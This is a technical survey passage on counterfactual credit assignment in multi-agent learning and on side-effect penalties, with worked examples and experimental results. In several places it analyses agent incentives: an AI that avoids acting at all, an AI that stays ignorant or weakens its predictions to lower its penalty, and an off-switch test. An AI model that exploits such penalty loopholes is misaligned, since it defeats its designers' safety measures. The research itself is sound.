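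The designer also has to know which agents to group. Twenty factories form 190 pairs. If the lake could survive nine polluters, the relevant groups would have ten factories each, and there are 184,756 such groups.

**Shapley values** avoid choosing a group by averaging over all of them. Let $v(Z)$ be the damage if the factories in group $Z$ do what they actually did and the rest don't dump. With $n$ factories in the set $N$, factory $i$'s share is

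$$\phi_i = \sum_{Z \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|Z|!\,(n-|Z|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(Z \cup \{i\}) - v(Z)\big]$$

This is the average damage that factory $i$ adds if the factories join in a random order. When all three dump, the second to join kills the lake. Each factory is second in two of the six possible orders, so its share of the damage is 2/6 × 6 = 2. When only A and B dump, their shares are 3 each and C's is 0.

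*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* lists the properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the total (efficiency), agents that contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry), and an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing (the null-player property).

In the lake example, Shapley charges also remove the trap. When three factories dump, each saves 1 and pays 2, so one has a reason to stop. The remaining two then pay 3 each, so another stops. The last can dump safely, and a second would have to pay 3 to join it, so the factories reach the best outcome, with only one dumping.

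They reach that outcome because the Shapley reward is not factored. The first factory to stop raises its own reward from −1 to 0 but lowers the team reward from −3 to −4. A factored reward would have discouraged it from stopping.

The remedy fails if dumping saves each polluter 2.5 instead of 1. The best outcome is still to have one polluter, but the shares must add up to 6, so an equal division among three charges each of them only 2. Each saves more than that by dumping, so all three continue.

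Shapley values still need a baseline, because the designer must decide what the factories outside $Z$ do. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* divides credit among one agent's successive actions instead of among several agents, but it also needs a baseline. It allows random actions, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own policy, and uses the last of these in training. If the designer used each factory's own policy as the baseline and the factories always dump, replacing a factory's action would change nothing, and all three shares would be 0.

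The other difficulty is the amount of computation, because twenty agents form 1,048,576 groups and the number doubles with each additional agent. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* reduces the work by sampling a group, simulating the result and using it to update every action's estimate at once. The estimates converge on the true values with more samples.

### Partners who are not there

In its usual form, D++ adds $n$ imagined copies of an agent and divides the gain by $n$:

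$$D^{++}_i = \frac{G(a \text{ with } n \text{ extra copies of agent } i) - G(a)}{n}$$

Suppose moving a piano takes two robots and is worth 10. A robot waiting alone beside the piano gets an ordinary difference reward of 0, because nothing changes if it leaves. If the counterfactual adds one imagined partner, the piano moves, so the waiting robot gets 10. When a real partner arrives and helps, the partner gets an ordinary difference reward of 10.

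The risk is that no partner comes. If the waiting robot could have earned the team 3 by sweeping, the team loses that 3, while the robot still receives a reward of 10 that assumes a partner's help.

Adding imagined partners helps when there is one agent too few, but not when there is one too many. In the lake example, adding a copy of a lone polluter kills the lake, so that factory gets −4 − 1 = −5, even though having one polluter is the best outcome. When three factories are dumping, a fourth does no further damage and saves another 1, so each of the three gets 1 for continuing to dump.

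### Side effects with several causes

Research on side effects began with single agents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) called the multi-agent case an open question and noted that a team has an advantage because one agent may be able to reverse another's side effects.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) proposes changing the environment, which avoids having to divide blame. In its example, self-driving cars speed through potholes, which gives passengers a bumpy ride and may damage the cars. The designer might lower the speed limit on a quiet road but fill the potholes on a busy one, which solves the problem for every car. This works if someone can change the environment without interfering with the cars' own tasks.

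Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, take on the division of blame directly. They consider robots that do no harm alone but cause trouble together, such as warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it. Their method, RECON, has four steps:

1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores side effects.
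2. A central monitor, which already knows how bad each side effect is, calculates the joint penalty.
3. RECON divides the penalty among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, putting its task first and its share of the penalty second.

To divide the penalty, RECON asks how much each robot could have reduced it alone. It changes only the features that matter for the side effect and that the robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries, and keeps everything else fixed. Let $R_N$ be the actual joint penalty, $R_N^{\min,i}$ the lowest that robot $i$ could have achieved, and $R_N^*$ the highest possible. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot $i$ pays

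$$B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\, R_N, \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_N^* + R_N - R_N^{\min,i}\big)$$

When all three factories dump into the lake, this formula gives each a $b_i$ of 3 and a charge of 2, the same as the Shapley value. The two agree here because the constant $R_N^*$ divides the penalty equally when no factory could have reduced it alone. When only A and B dump, the formula charges them 2.4 each and charges C 1.2, though C did nothing to harm the lake. Rustagi and Saisubramanian designed the rule to charge agents less if they are already doing their best, but it doesn't exempt them.

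Their simulations used a penalty that grows more slowly as more robots join in, so redundancy appears in a milder form. If $N$ robots block a corridor and the penalty is $\ln(N+1)$, ten robots cause a penalty of 2.40. Removing one robot reduces it by only 0.095, so if each robot is penalized by the reduction from removing it alone, the ten penalties add up to 0.95, about 40% of the total.

They also tested two real robots on a simulated sample-collecting job, on a map where the robots could not avoid side effects completely:

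| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| No attempt to avoid side effects | 40.33% |
| Difference reward | 38.86% |
| Considerate reward, adapted from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | 46.83% |
| RECON with learned generalization | 10.33% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how blame was divided. The RECON robots also used a learned model that predicted penalties in situations their first plans had not covered, and the difference-reward robots did not. The difference reward was also unusual because, according to the printed formula, it compared the actual penalty with the worst penalty the robot could have caused, rather than with the penalty if the robot were left out.

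Rustagi and Saisubramanian judge that both Shapley values and D++ require too much computation for problems with a few hundred agents. With 100 agents, RECON took 4 to 205 minutes, depending on the task, while the difference reward took 3 to 174 minutes.

### Removing one language model from a team

In a team of language models, a designer can easily let the other agents respond to the counterfactual by deleting or replacing a message and rerunning the models that act after it. Those models may then write something different, even though their policies stay the same.

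*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* does this with two models. A Thinker writes out its reasoning about a maths problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The method (CCPO) computes the Thinker's credit by having the Solver also answer from the problem alone, then subtracting that answer's score from the pair's score. If the Solver is right either way, the Thinker gets 0. If the Thinker's reasoning leads the Solver from a right answer to a wrong one, the credit is negative. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward mixes the pair's score with its own solo score.

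The pairs trained on 7,500 problems. Accuracy on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems, was:

| Model used for both roles | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO-trained pair with the Thinker removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | Not reported |

The gains are 5 to 11 more problems solved, from one training run each, and CCPO used extra computation to score the solo answers. Results on other tests varied more. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, CCPO raised the smallest model's accuracy from 20% to 35% but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm and the model OLMo 3 7B, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500, against 87.0% for the shared reward. The last column shows that the Solvers used the Thinkers' messages, though for two of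 the models the Solver alone did about as well as the full pair trained on the shared reward.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence rather than the value of the message it sent. Their method, C3, keeps the agent and replaces the message with others it might have written. The later agents then complete the task, and each message's credit is its average result minus the average for the alternatives.

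One test of how far the two approaches differ used 150 maths problems and a team of three models, and compared the first model's usual messages with an empty one. On the 52 problems where its messages strongly influenced the answer and differed in value, the average gap between the usual and empty messages was 0.20, ignoring direction, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1. Some of that is sampling noise, since the estimate for the usual messages came from only 16 runs per problem. When direction was counted, the gaps mostly cancelled out, with an average of +0.02, so the empty message sometimes did better than the usual ones.

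Chen and colleagues note that the gap shifts the credit of every message at a given point by the same amount, so it doesn't change which message is best. This limits its effect on training, but the gap does matter when someone uses the credits to compare agents.

The training experiments compared C3 with MAPPO and with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. With messages limited to 512 tokens (word fragments), a team of two Qwen3 4B models averaged 82.8% on MATH500 over five runs with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO and 69.3% with MAPPO. With a limit of 2,048, the untrained team already scored 88.5%, and training brought it to 89.5% with C3 and 88.9% with MAPPO. Neither experiment included agent removal, so they don't show whether replacing messages trains a better team than removing agents does.

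Both methods still change one agent at a time. If two Thinkers each give the Solver the same essential hint, deleting either hint alone changes nothing, so both Thinkers get 0, like the three polluting factories. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* acknowledges that removing one role at a time is not a full Shapley calculation and can be biased when agents interact strongly. Chen and colleagues mention another 2026 method, SHARP, that uses Shapley values for language-model teams.

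A game designed by Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, has the opposite problem, in which an agent's help is worth little unless its partner helps too. Each of two agents has to choose an option, and one option is secretly unsafe. An agent can answer an easy question for a reward of its own, or pay to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe and post a warning. If an agent without a warning chooses wrongly, the team's scores are:

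| Agents that pay for information | Team score |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.55 |
| One | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.35 |

Giving up reward for information is worth 0.35 to an agent if its partner does the same and −0.15 if it doesn't. So if two agents start by ignoring each other, neither has a reason to change alone.

Malenfant's training method, CREDIT, replays the game with and without an agent's purchase of information and regenerates every later step the purchase could affect. At first, it also supplies correct warnings and a partner that acts on them, so the agent can learn to buy information before its own partner has learned to use it. To prevent guessing, CREDIT tests each visible situation with different hidden dangers and counts only the smallest gain.

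That precaution addresses a failure Malenfant had found when optimizing Muse Spark 1.1's instructions for the game score alone. Success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped buying information, because they had learned that the most attractive option was the unsafe one. When Malenfant reversed that pattern, success fell to 0%. With CREDIT, five models learned to rely on bought information and kept doing so when the pattern changed. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 reliably completed every step, while the three smaller models often failed to act on the warnings they received.

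## How is the counterfactual estimated, and what do errors cost?

Nobody observes what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, so a designer has to calculate, simulate or predict it. The main methods have different requirements:

| Method | What the designer needs | Where errors come from |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the reward function on an altered joint action | The formula for the team reward | No error for the current step, but it leaves out later effects |
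| Replaying a simulator from a saved state | A simulator that can return to any moment, and an extra run for each alternative | Random events, if the runs don't share them |
| Learned reward model | Records of states, joint actions and rewards | Joint actions that the records seldom contain |
| Learned critic | Records of long-run returns | The same gaps, plus targets that move as the agents learn |
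| Learned world model | Records of how one state leads to the next | Prediction errors that build up over simulated steps |

The first two methods are exact when they are available. In the bar problem, each agent could calculate its credit from the attendance formula. Moghaddasi describes a 2014 method, CLEAN, that also uses a known formula. Each agent always takes its current best action and calculates what the team would have scored if it had tried something else, so its experiments never affect its teammates. Tumer and Agogino had no such formula for air traffic in 2007, so they ran their simulator once more for each agent. Replay is easy with language models because the text written so far is the saved state.

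Castellini and colleagues measured the errors of their learned reward model and COMA's critic, both on situations that the trained agents reached and on random combinations of states and actions. The reward model's errors stayed small as the team grew in the predator task, but in the rover task its errors on random combinations grew with the team. That may be why Dr.ReinforceR, which uses the learned model, fell behind the version with the true reward function. COMA's critic had larger errors in the rover task. With many predators its errors became very small, but by then it was accurately predicting the returns of a poor policy.

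### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The effect of an error depends on where it enters the formula. Suppose robot B is lifting, and robot A lifts 40% of the time, sweeps 40% and idles 20%. The team's reward is 12 when A lifts, 10 when it sweeps and 7 when it idles, but a learned model wrongly predicts 13 for sweeping. This error raises the estimated average reward under A's policy from 10.2 to 11.4.

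| How the designer computes A's credit | Credit for lifting, sweeping, idling | Average change in lifting score | Average change in sweeping score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.8, −0.2, −3.2 | +0.72 | −0.08 |
| Observed reward minus the model's average | 0.6, −1.4, −4.4 | +0.72 | −0.08 |
| Model's prediction minus the model's average | 0.6, 1.6, −4.4 | +0.24 | +0.64 |

Dr.ReinforceR uses the second formula, so the error shifts all three credits equally and doesn't change the average update. With the third formula, which COMA uses, the same error causes A to learn to sweep.

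A side-effect penalty lacks this protection, because an error in the baseline looks like an impact. If the wind is about to break a vase but the model predicts that the vase will stay whole, the robot is penalized for the breakage and so has a reason to catch the vase. If the model wrongly predicts that the wind will break a vase, the robot can smash it without penalty.

### Checking credit against replay

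Moghaddasi's wildfire benchmark, FLARE (November 2026), tests learned credit directly. A fire starts in a random 5-by-5 square on a 64-by-64 map and spreads partly by chance for up to 100 steps. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it. At each step, every agent picks one of 20 actions, each combining a move with a way of suppressing the fire. An agent sees only the area around it and a rough summary of the whole fire. The simulator can save any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and replay it with a different action and the same random events.

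For training, Moghaddasi computed the one-step credit described earlier from replays with and without an agent's water or firebreak. To grade critics, Moghaddasi started from a saved moment and replayed the rest of the episode with each of one agent's 20 actions, under 16 sets of random events. Teammates' actions stayed fixed for the first step, and after that all agents reacted to what happened in that replay.

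The training comparison used eight runs for each signal and tested the resulting teams on 30 new fires:

| Training signal | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| One-step credit from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

Replayed credit beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of runs. It also kept its lead when Moghaddasi changed the rules to make ground crews refill their water and to let firebreaks start from burned ground. With both changes, the shared reward ended at 21.2%, the local reward at 17.5% and replayed credit at 11.3%.

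The critic also gave each agent its own feedback, but this did not help. This may have been because four of the eight policies had hit a limit on their action scores and stopped changing, but removing the limit did not solve the problem. The burn score was 27.3% without the limit, and 26.9% when the critic also learned from replayed outcomes of actions the agents had not taken. Both versions did worse than the shared reward in all eight pairs.

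Moghaddasi then graded four critics whose policies had not frozen. The last three columns are in thousandths of a unit of return, where one unit is the whole map burning for the maximum time:

| Critic | Variation in returns explained | Typical error in predicted return | Typical size of replayed credit | Typical error in critic's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 11.7 | 0.14 | 1.26 |
| B | 91% | 15.9 | 0.12 | 1.79 |
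| C | 95% | 11.6 | 0.07 | 1.12 |
| D | 94% | 13.4 | 0.17 | 2.09 |

The critics predicted returns well because most of the variation in returns comes from the fire. But their prediction error was roughly 80 to 160 times as large as a typical action's credit. The credits they assigned to actions were 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large at earlier moments with 64 replays per action. Noise inflates the credit estimated from replays, so the ratio of the critics' credit to the replayed credit rises as more replays reduce the noise.

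Credits that are too large might do no harm on that account alone, since the learning algorithm rescales them before using them. Ranking the actions correctly matters more, but the replays were too noisy to establish the true order, even when Moghaddasi ran 256 per action for one critic. Still, there are signs that the rankings were poor. Each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, just as it had before training. The critics also assigned credit at moments when no action changed the outcome in any replay.

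The benchmark therefore shows that accurate one-step credit improves learning, but its agents were not trained on accurate credit for the whole episode. One-step credit does not reward a firebreak for the spread it blocks later. Dr.Reinforce undervalued opening the loading door for the same reason. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a simple scripted strategy still beat the trained agents on two of five kinds of fire.

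### Sharing the random events

Replay is much more precise when both runs share the same random events. For two returns $G$ and $G'$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(G - G') = \operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(G') - 2\operatorname{Cov}(G, G')$$

When the two runs share events, their returns rise and fall together, so the covariance is large and most of the noise cancels. When Moghaddasi gave the runs separate events, the variance of the one-step credit was 934 times larger. Almost 47% of the credits were negative, although fighting the fire can never increase burning in this simulator.

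### Editing the past instead of imagining the future

Most real environments can't be rewound to try another action. An ordinary world model can predict what that action would lead to, but it samples new random events. A counterfactual world model starts from what actually happened and predicts only what the other action would have changed.

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, used such a model for the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. They trained an ordinary image-generating model on recorded play. To estimate what would have happened if the player had jumped, they found the random input that would make the model reproduce the observed frame, then generated the frame again from that input with a jump. The edited frames mostly kept the obstacles from the observed frames.

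Their training method, RLB, generates several alternative versions of each run and uses their average return as the baseline. If the model is wrong, the average update is biased, but by no more than

$$\lVert \text{bias} \rVert \le z_{\max}\, \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the average absolute error in the expected returns that the model predicts and $z_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the method multiplies a return in an update. For robot A's lifting score, that factor is at most 0.6. If the predicted returns are off by 0.5 on average, the bias is at most 0.3, compared with a correct update of 0.72. If they are off by more than 1.2, the bound no longer rules out an update in the wrong direction.

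Kim and colleagues also prove that the bias bound halves when the model is given four times as many pairs of outcomes with the same random events. But the bound grows roughly with the square of the episode's length.

Sharing random events across runs reduces noise only if luck alone causes more variation than the interaction between luck and actions. For groups of four runs, Kim and colleagues guarantee an improvement over independent runs when luck alone causes at least 3.8 times as much variation as the interaction.

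Over 15 training runs, agents using the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, against 7.9% for agents using the ordinary model. The rate for the ordinary model varied so much between runs that a few failures could explain most of the gap.

Another experiment is closer to difference rewards, because many agents share one reward and each treats the others' contributions as luck. Exact counterfactuals for ten agents would take 31 runs of the environment per update. A learned counterfactual model needs only one run, because each agent can observe what the others contributed and only has to predict its own effect.

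*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses no world model. In its example, Alice plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce Alice's mistakes. The paper's baseline uses information that becomes available later, such as Megan's skill, so Alice gets little credit for the win. This information must not depend on what Alice did, or the baseline will remove some of her effect.

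### What ordinary records cannot show

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that records of actions and outcomes alone can't reveal what another action would have done on a particular occasion. Suppose records show that a vase breaks half the time whether a robot walks past or waits. The same gusts of wind might break it either way, so that the robot's choice never makes a difference. But the records would look the same if every gust that breaks the vase when the robot waits would miss it when the robot walks past, and vice versa, so that the robot's choice always makes a difference.

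This doesn't matter for training, since Kim and colleagues prove that any account of the randomness that fits the environment's probabilities gives the right average update, provided the counterfactuals are exact under that account. It matters a great deal for a side-effect penalty, because a penalty on any change to the vase would always be 0 in the first world and always 1 in the second.

*Counterfactual World Models* gets around the problem by assuming that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. The outcome of another action $a'$ is then approximately

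$$\hat z(a') = z + \big[m(a') - m(a)\big]$$

where $z$ is the observed outcome of the actual action $a$, and $m$ is an ordinary model's prediction for each action. Suppose the model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres on its actual heading and 14 on another. If a hidden current carries it 12 metres, the estimate for the other heading is 12 + 14 − 10 = 16.

The paper proves that the share of the disturbance's variance left unexplained shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter. In four simulators, the method explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46% for the same models without the correction. The method can fail at sudden contacts and when the disturbance scales the action, as a worn motor does. The failure at sudden contacts is a serious limit for side-effect penalties, since they must cover events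 like a robot knocking over a vase.

### Which penalties used a perfect model?

Most of the evidence on side-effect baselines comes from experiments in which the agent didn't have to learn the comparison:

| Experiment | Where the comparison came from |
|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 gridworlds | A perfect model |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 gridworlds | A perfect model, except for one agent that learned from experience |
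| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 gridworlds | The agents' own experience of no-ops |
| Wainwright and Eckersley, SafeLife | A record of the starting board |
| Turner and colleagues, SafeLife | Learned values for the action and for a no-op |
| *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) | Learned values for imagined situations |

There is little direct evidence on how estimation errors affect these agents, and it is mixed. Turner and colleagues' agent failed the off-switch test only when it had no model. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 agents did about as well with learned no-op outcomes as with a perfect model.

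### When every action changes the weather

Even a perfect model can give an unhelpful comparison in a chaotic environment, where tiny differences grow. If a disturbance of one part in a million doubles every day, it becomes as large as the quantity it disturbs in about 20 days. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) shows that slight errors in the starting conditions or parameters can produce very different counterfactual trajectories, even for someone who knows the governing equations.

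The forum post *test cases for impact regularisation methods* gives the example of an AI system that has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or start an ice age, which would cool it more efficiently. Both kinds of cooling eventually move almost every air molecule in the atmosphere. If the penalty measures molecules, both count as the maximum deviation of 1. Suppose normal cooling earns 5 and the ice age earns 6:

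| Penalty weight β | Do nothing | Cool normally | Start an ice age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The system does not cool the building normally at any weight. Lindner and colleagues call this an inaction incentive. They expect it to be stronger for more capable agents, which can predict more of the small consequences of each action.

Measuring average temperatures instead of molecules would separate normal cooling from an ice age. But in another test case, normal cooling changes which uninhabited places hurricanes hit, while a more drastic option sends the hurricanes to industrial countries. Both options produce about the same number of hurricanes, so the measure has to include where they land, which is also chaotic. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the deviation measure has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

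### Probabilities instead of single trajectories

Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing how likely each outcome is with and without the AI, instead of comparing two particular histories. With $X$ for the AI being switched on and $V_w$ for a description of world $w$, one version of their penalty is

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a storm will hit a city next month. If normal cooling reshuffles the weather without making storms there more likely, the probability is 0.3 with or without the cooling, so the penalty is 0. Two individual histories, one with the cooling and one without, would still differ on whether the storm hits 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. If the AI deliberately steers a storm into the city, the probability rises from 0.3 to 1, and the penalty is 0.7.

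Sharing random events is the other way to remove luck from a comparison. The two methods agree in some cases and not in others:

| Situation | Two separate histories | Two histories with shared random events | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot affect the storm | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Any action reshuffles the storms | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| The AI steers a storm into the city | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
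| A robot breaks exactly the vases that would have survived and saves the rest, half of each | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

(The two history columns give average penalties, with a charge of 1 whenever the outcomes differ. The last column gives the difference between the two probabilities.)

Using the same random events in the actual and counterfactual histories works well when the agent's influence stays local, and it makes it possible to identify which particular vase the robot broke. It also handles Krakovna's example of a diner who may or may not walk in, because the diner appears in both histories or in neither. It stops helping when a small change spreads to everything else, which may partly explain why Moghaddasi's replays were precise over one step but noisy over a whole episode.

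Comparing probabilities works for chaotic events but misses harms that cancel out across cases. It would rate the two medical treatments as identical because both led to 80% survival, although one of them killed patients who would have recovered. It can also take far more simulation. With 100 runs of each world, the estimated difference in the storm's probability has a standard error of about 0.065, even if the true difference is 0. With shared events, one pair of runs is enough when the AI cannot affect the storm.

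Armstrong and Levinstein's formula can also make the penalty too small when the world is described in detail. They suggest using millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. But with just 20 independent yes-or-no variables, each at 50%, every combination has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI rigs one variable, such as the result of an election, the probability of each combination either doubles or falls to zero, so the penalty, which is the largest difference, is still about one in a million. Comparing the variables one at a time would give a penalty of 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein do mention that softer versions of the maximum could work.

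The penalty also depends on how much the AI knows. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter who will decide an election. If the AI can't tell how breakfast will affect the vote, each candidate's chance is 50% either way and the penalty is 0. If it knows that apricots will elect Alice and biscuits will elect Bob, and the voter would otherwise have eaten apricots, serving biscuits gives a penalty of 1. They see this dependence as an advantage, because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* considers a version where breakfast has a known effect, and its author doubts that the AI should be free to serve biscuits, since an AI that could settle many close decisions would have a lot of influence.

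Because the penalty depends on what the AI knows, the AI also has a reason to stay ignorant. It could lower its penalty by not investigating the consequences of its actions, or by replacing its prediction method with a worse one. Armstrong and Levinstein list changes to the prediction method as an unsolved problem. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues recommended penalties based on probabilities but knew of no working example.

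## What can each field borrow from the other?

Researchers have already carried a few ideas between the two fields. Rustagi and Saisubramanian used credit assignment from multi-agent learning to divide a side-effect penalty among robots. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same kind of joint side effect. In one of its simulated worlds, neighbouring robots make a loud noise if they push boxes at the same time. The robots learned the joint penalty with their neighbours and chose their actions together, which worked better than splitting the penalty equally.

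*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) applies something like an impact penalty within a team. Each agent is penalized for the power its teammates have over it, measured as how much its return would fall if a teammate spent one step trying to hurt it. The counterfactual is the teammate's most harmful action rather than a no-op. In a cooking game, agents trained this way gave each other less power than agents trained on the task alone.

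| Idea | Moves from | Moves to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a penalty by counterfactual blame | Credit | Side effects | Published: Rustagi and Saisubramanian |
| Penalizing power over teammates | Side effects | Teams | Published: Li and Dennis |
| Policy-average baseline | Credit | Side effects | Untested |
| Measuring how often two rewards rank actions alike | Credit | Side effects | Published for other rewards, untested for penalties |
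| Small worlds that isolate one bad incentive | Side effects | Credit | Untested for baselines in team rewards |
| Rules for a safe default | Side effects | Credit | Published piecemeal, untested as a set |

The calculations below check the logic of the untested ideas, but no published experiment appears to have tried them.

### A policy-average baseline excuses habits

Averaging over the agent's own policy works well in difference rewards, so it is a natural candidate for side-effect penalties. Suppose a robot breaks a vase 90% of the times it passes one. Its attainable utility is 10 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken, so the average under its policy is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The penalties are then:

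| Baseline and measure | Breaking the vase | Sparing the vase |
|---|---|---|
| No-op, either measure | 10 | 0 |
| Policy average, absolute value | 1 | 9 |
| Policy average, losses only | 1 | 0 |

If the penalty uses absolute values, it is nine times as large for sparing the vase as for breaking it. Counting only losses removes the penalty for sparing the vase, but the penalty for breaking it is still only a tenth of what it should be.

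A difference reward doesn't have this problem because it keeps the sign of the difference. Subtracting the average of 1 from both outcomes gives −1 for breaking the vase and +9 for sparing it. The gap is 10 no matter how often the robot breaks vases.

The habit can also grow. Suppose breaking the vase saves time worth 2, the penalty weight β is 1, and the measure counts only losses. A robot that breaks vases with probability $p$ then gets an average total of

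$$2p - 10p(1-p)$$

The robot's score is 0 if it never breaks a vase, −1.5 if it breaks half of them and 2 if it breaks them all, so the best policy is to break every vase. The penalty applies only to unpredictable behaviour. In a deterministic world, any policy without randomness avoids it completely, because the policy's average outcome is the same as its actual outcome.

Treating the average as a constant during each update, as Foerster and colleagues do in COMA, doesn't solve this. The penalty for breaking a vase is $10(1-p)$, which is less than the 2 the robot saves by breaking it whenever $p$ is above 80%. A robot that starts with $p$ at 90% would learn to break vases even more often.

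### Does freezing the policy repair it?

A designer could average over a reference policy that stays fixed throughout training. Turner's "dumber" policy, trained separately and used as the stepwise default, is one version. If the reference policy breaks a fraction $q$ of vases, the penalty for breaking a vase under a losses-only measure stays at $10(1-q)$, whatever the robot learns.

Freezing the reference stops the habit from growing, but the robot is still penalized too little for harm the reference also causes, like the coffee that the dumber driver spilled. If the reference breaks 90% of vases, β has to rise above 2 before the robot spares them, which more than doubles every other penalty, and if the reference breaks them all, no value of β is high enough.

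*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed comparison for harm to people:

$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot HR(X_t; a, a')$$

Here $Y_t$ is the outcome, $X_t$ describes the situation, and $HR$ is the rate at which action $a$ does harm compared with the reference action $a'$. The designer can specify $a'$ in advance or take it from a baseline policy. One of the paper's examples is surgery for early-stage patients, which can leave them worse off than a less invasive treatment would. The penalty would count this harm only if the less invasive treatment were the reference. If the baseline policy came from a hospital that always operated, the penalty would compare surgery with itself.

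A frozen reference has other drawbacks. A better agent may reach situations the reference never learned to handle. An agent can also be penalized for copying a reference that acts randomly. A robot that breaks 10% of vases, the same rate as its reference, is still penalized 9 for each breakage, or 0.9 per vase on average. Using the reference's most likely action instead of its average fixes this but ignores harm that the reference causes only occasionally.

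### Testing whether a penalty ranks actions correctly

The second idea to borrow is a way of checking a reward before training any agent on it. In *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, Agogino and Tumer (2005) measured how factored a reward is as a percentage, rather than as a yes-or-no property. They changed one agent's state, kept the others fixed, and counted how often that agent's reward and the team reward moved in the same direction.

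One test of this method used 30 simulated rovers that had to observe scattered points of interest, with states generated by random actions. A reward for each rover's own observations, which ignored what the others had already seen, disagreed with the team reward more often than chance in parts of the state space. In the harder of two environments, choosing a good reward by comparing candidates with the team reward in this way was about a hundred times faster than running full training simulations.

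For a side-effect penalty, comparing with the task reward would be pointless, since a working penalty is supposed to disagree with it. The comparison should be with the designer's true objective $W$. Let $U = r - \beta d$ be the agent's penalized reward. Over $n$ pairs of actions, the score is

$$F = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbf{1}\Big[\big(U(x) - U(y)\big)\big(W(x) - W(y)\big) > 0\Big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if both rank the pair the same way and 0 otherwise.

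Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that makes a good test case. An AI system chooses between reactions and receives a penalty based on the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that isn't running. Suppose reaction A makes product worth 10 and releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste, while reaction B makes product worth 9 and releases 5 tonnes of harmless waste. The designer counts each tonne of toxic waste as a loss of 10, so the true values are −10 for A, 9 for B and 0 for shutting down.

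| What the penalty measures | β | Shut down | Reaction A | Reaction B | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All waste | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1 of 3 |
| All waste | 3 | 0 | 4 | −6 | 0 of 3 |
| All waste | 6 | 0 | −2 | −21 | 1 of 3 |
| Toxic waste | 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Toxic waste | 6 | 0 | −2 | 9 | 3 of 3 |

When the penalty measures all waste, no value of the weight β puts more than one pair in the correct order. This test result means the designer should change the deviation measure instead of continuing to tune β.

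A high score can be misleading, because the agent only takes the action it ranks first. Suppose it has 20 actions, and the penalized reward ranks them correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 19 of the 190 pairs are wrong, so the score is 90%, but the agent picks the worst action. The designer should therefore also report how much less true value the agent's top-ranked action has than the best action.

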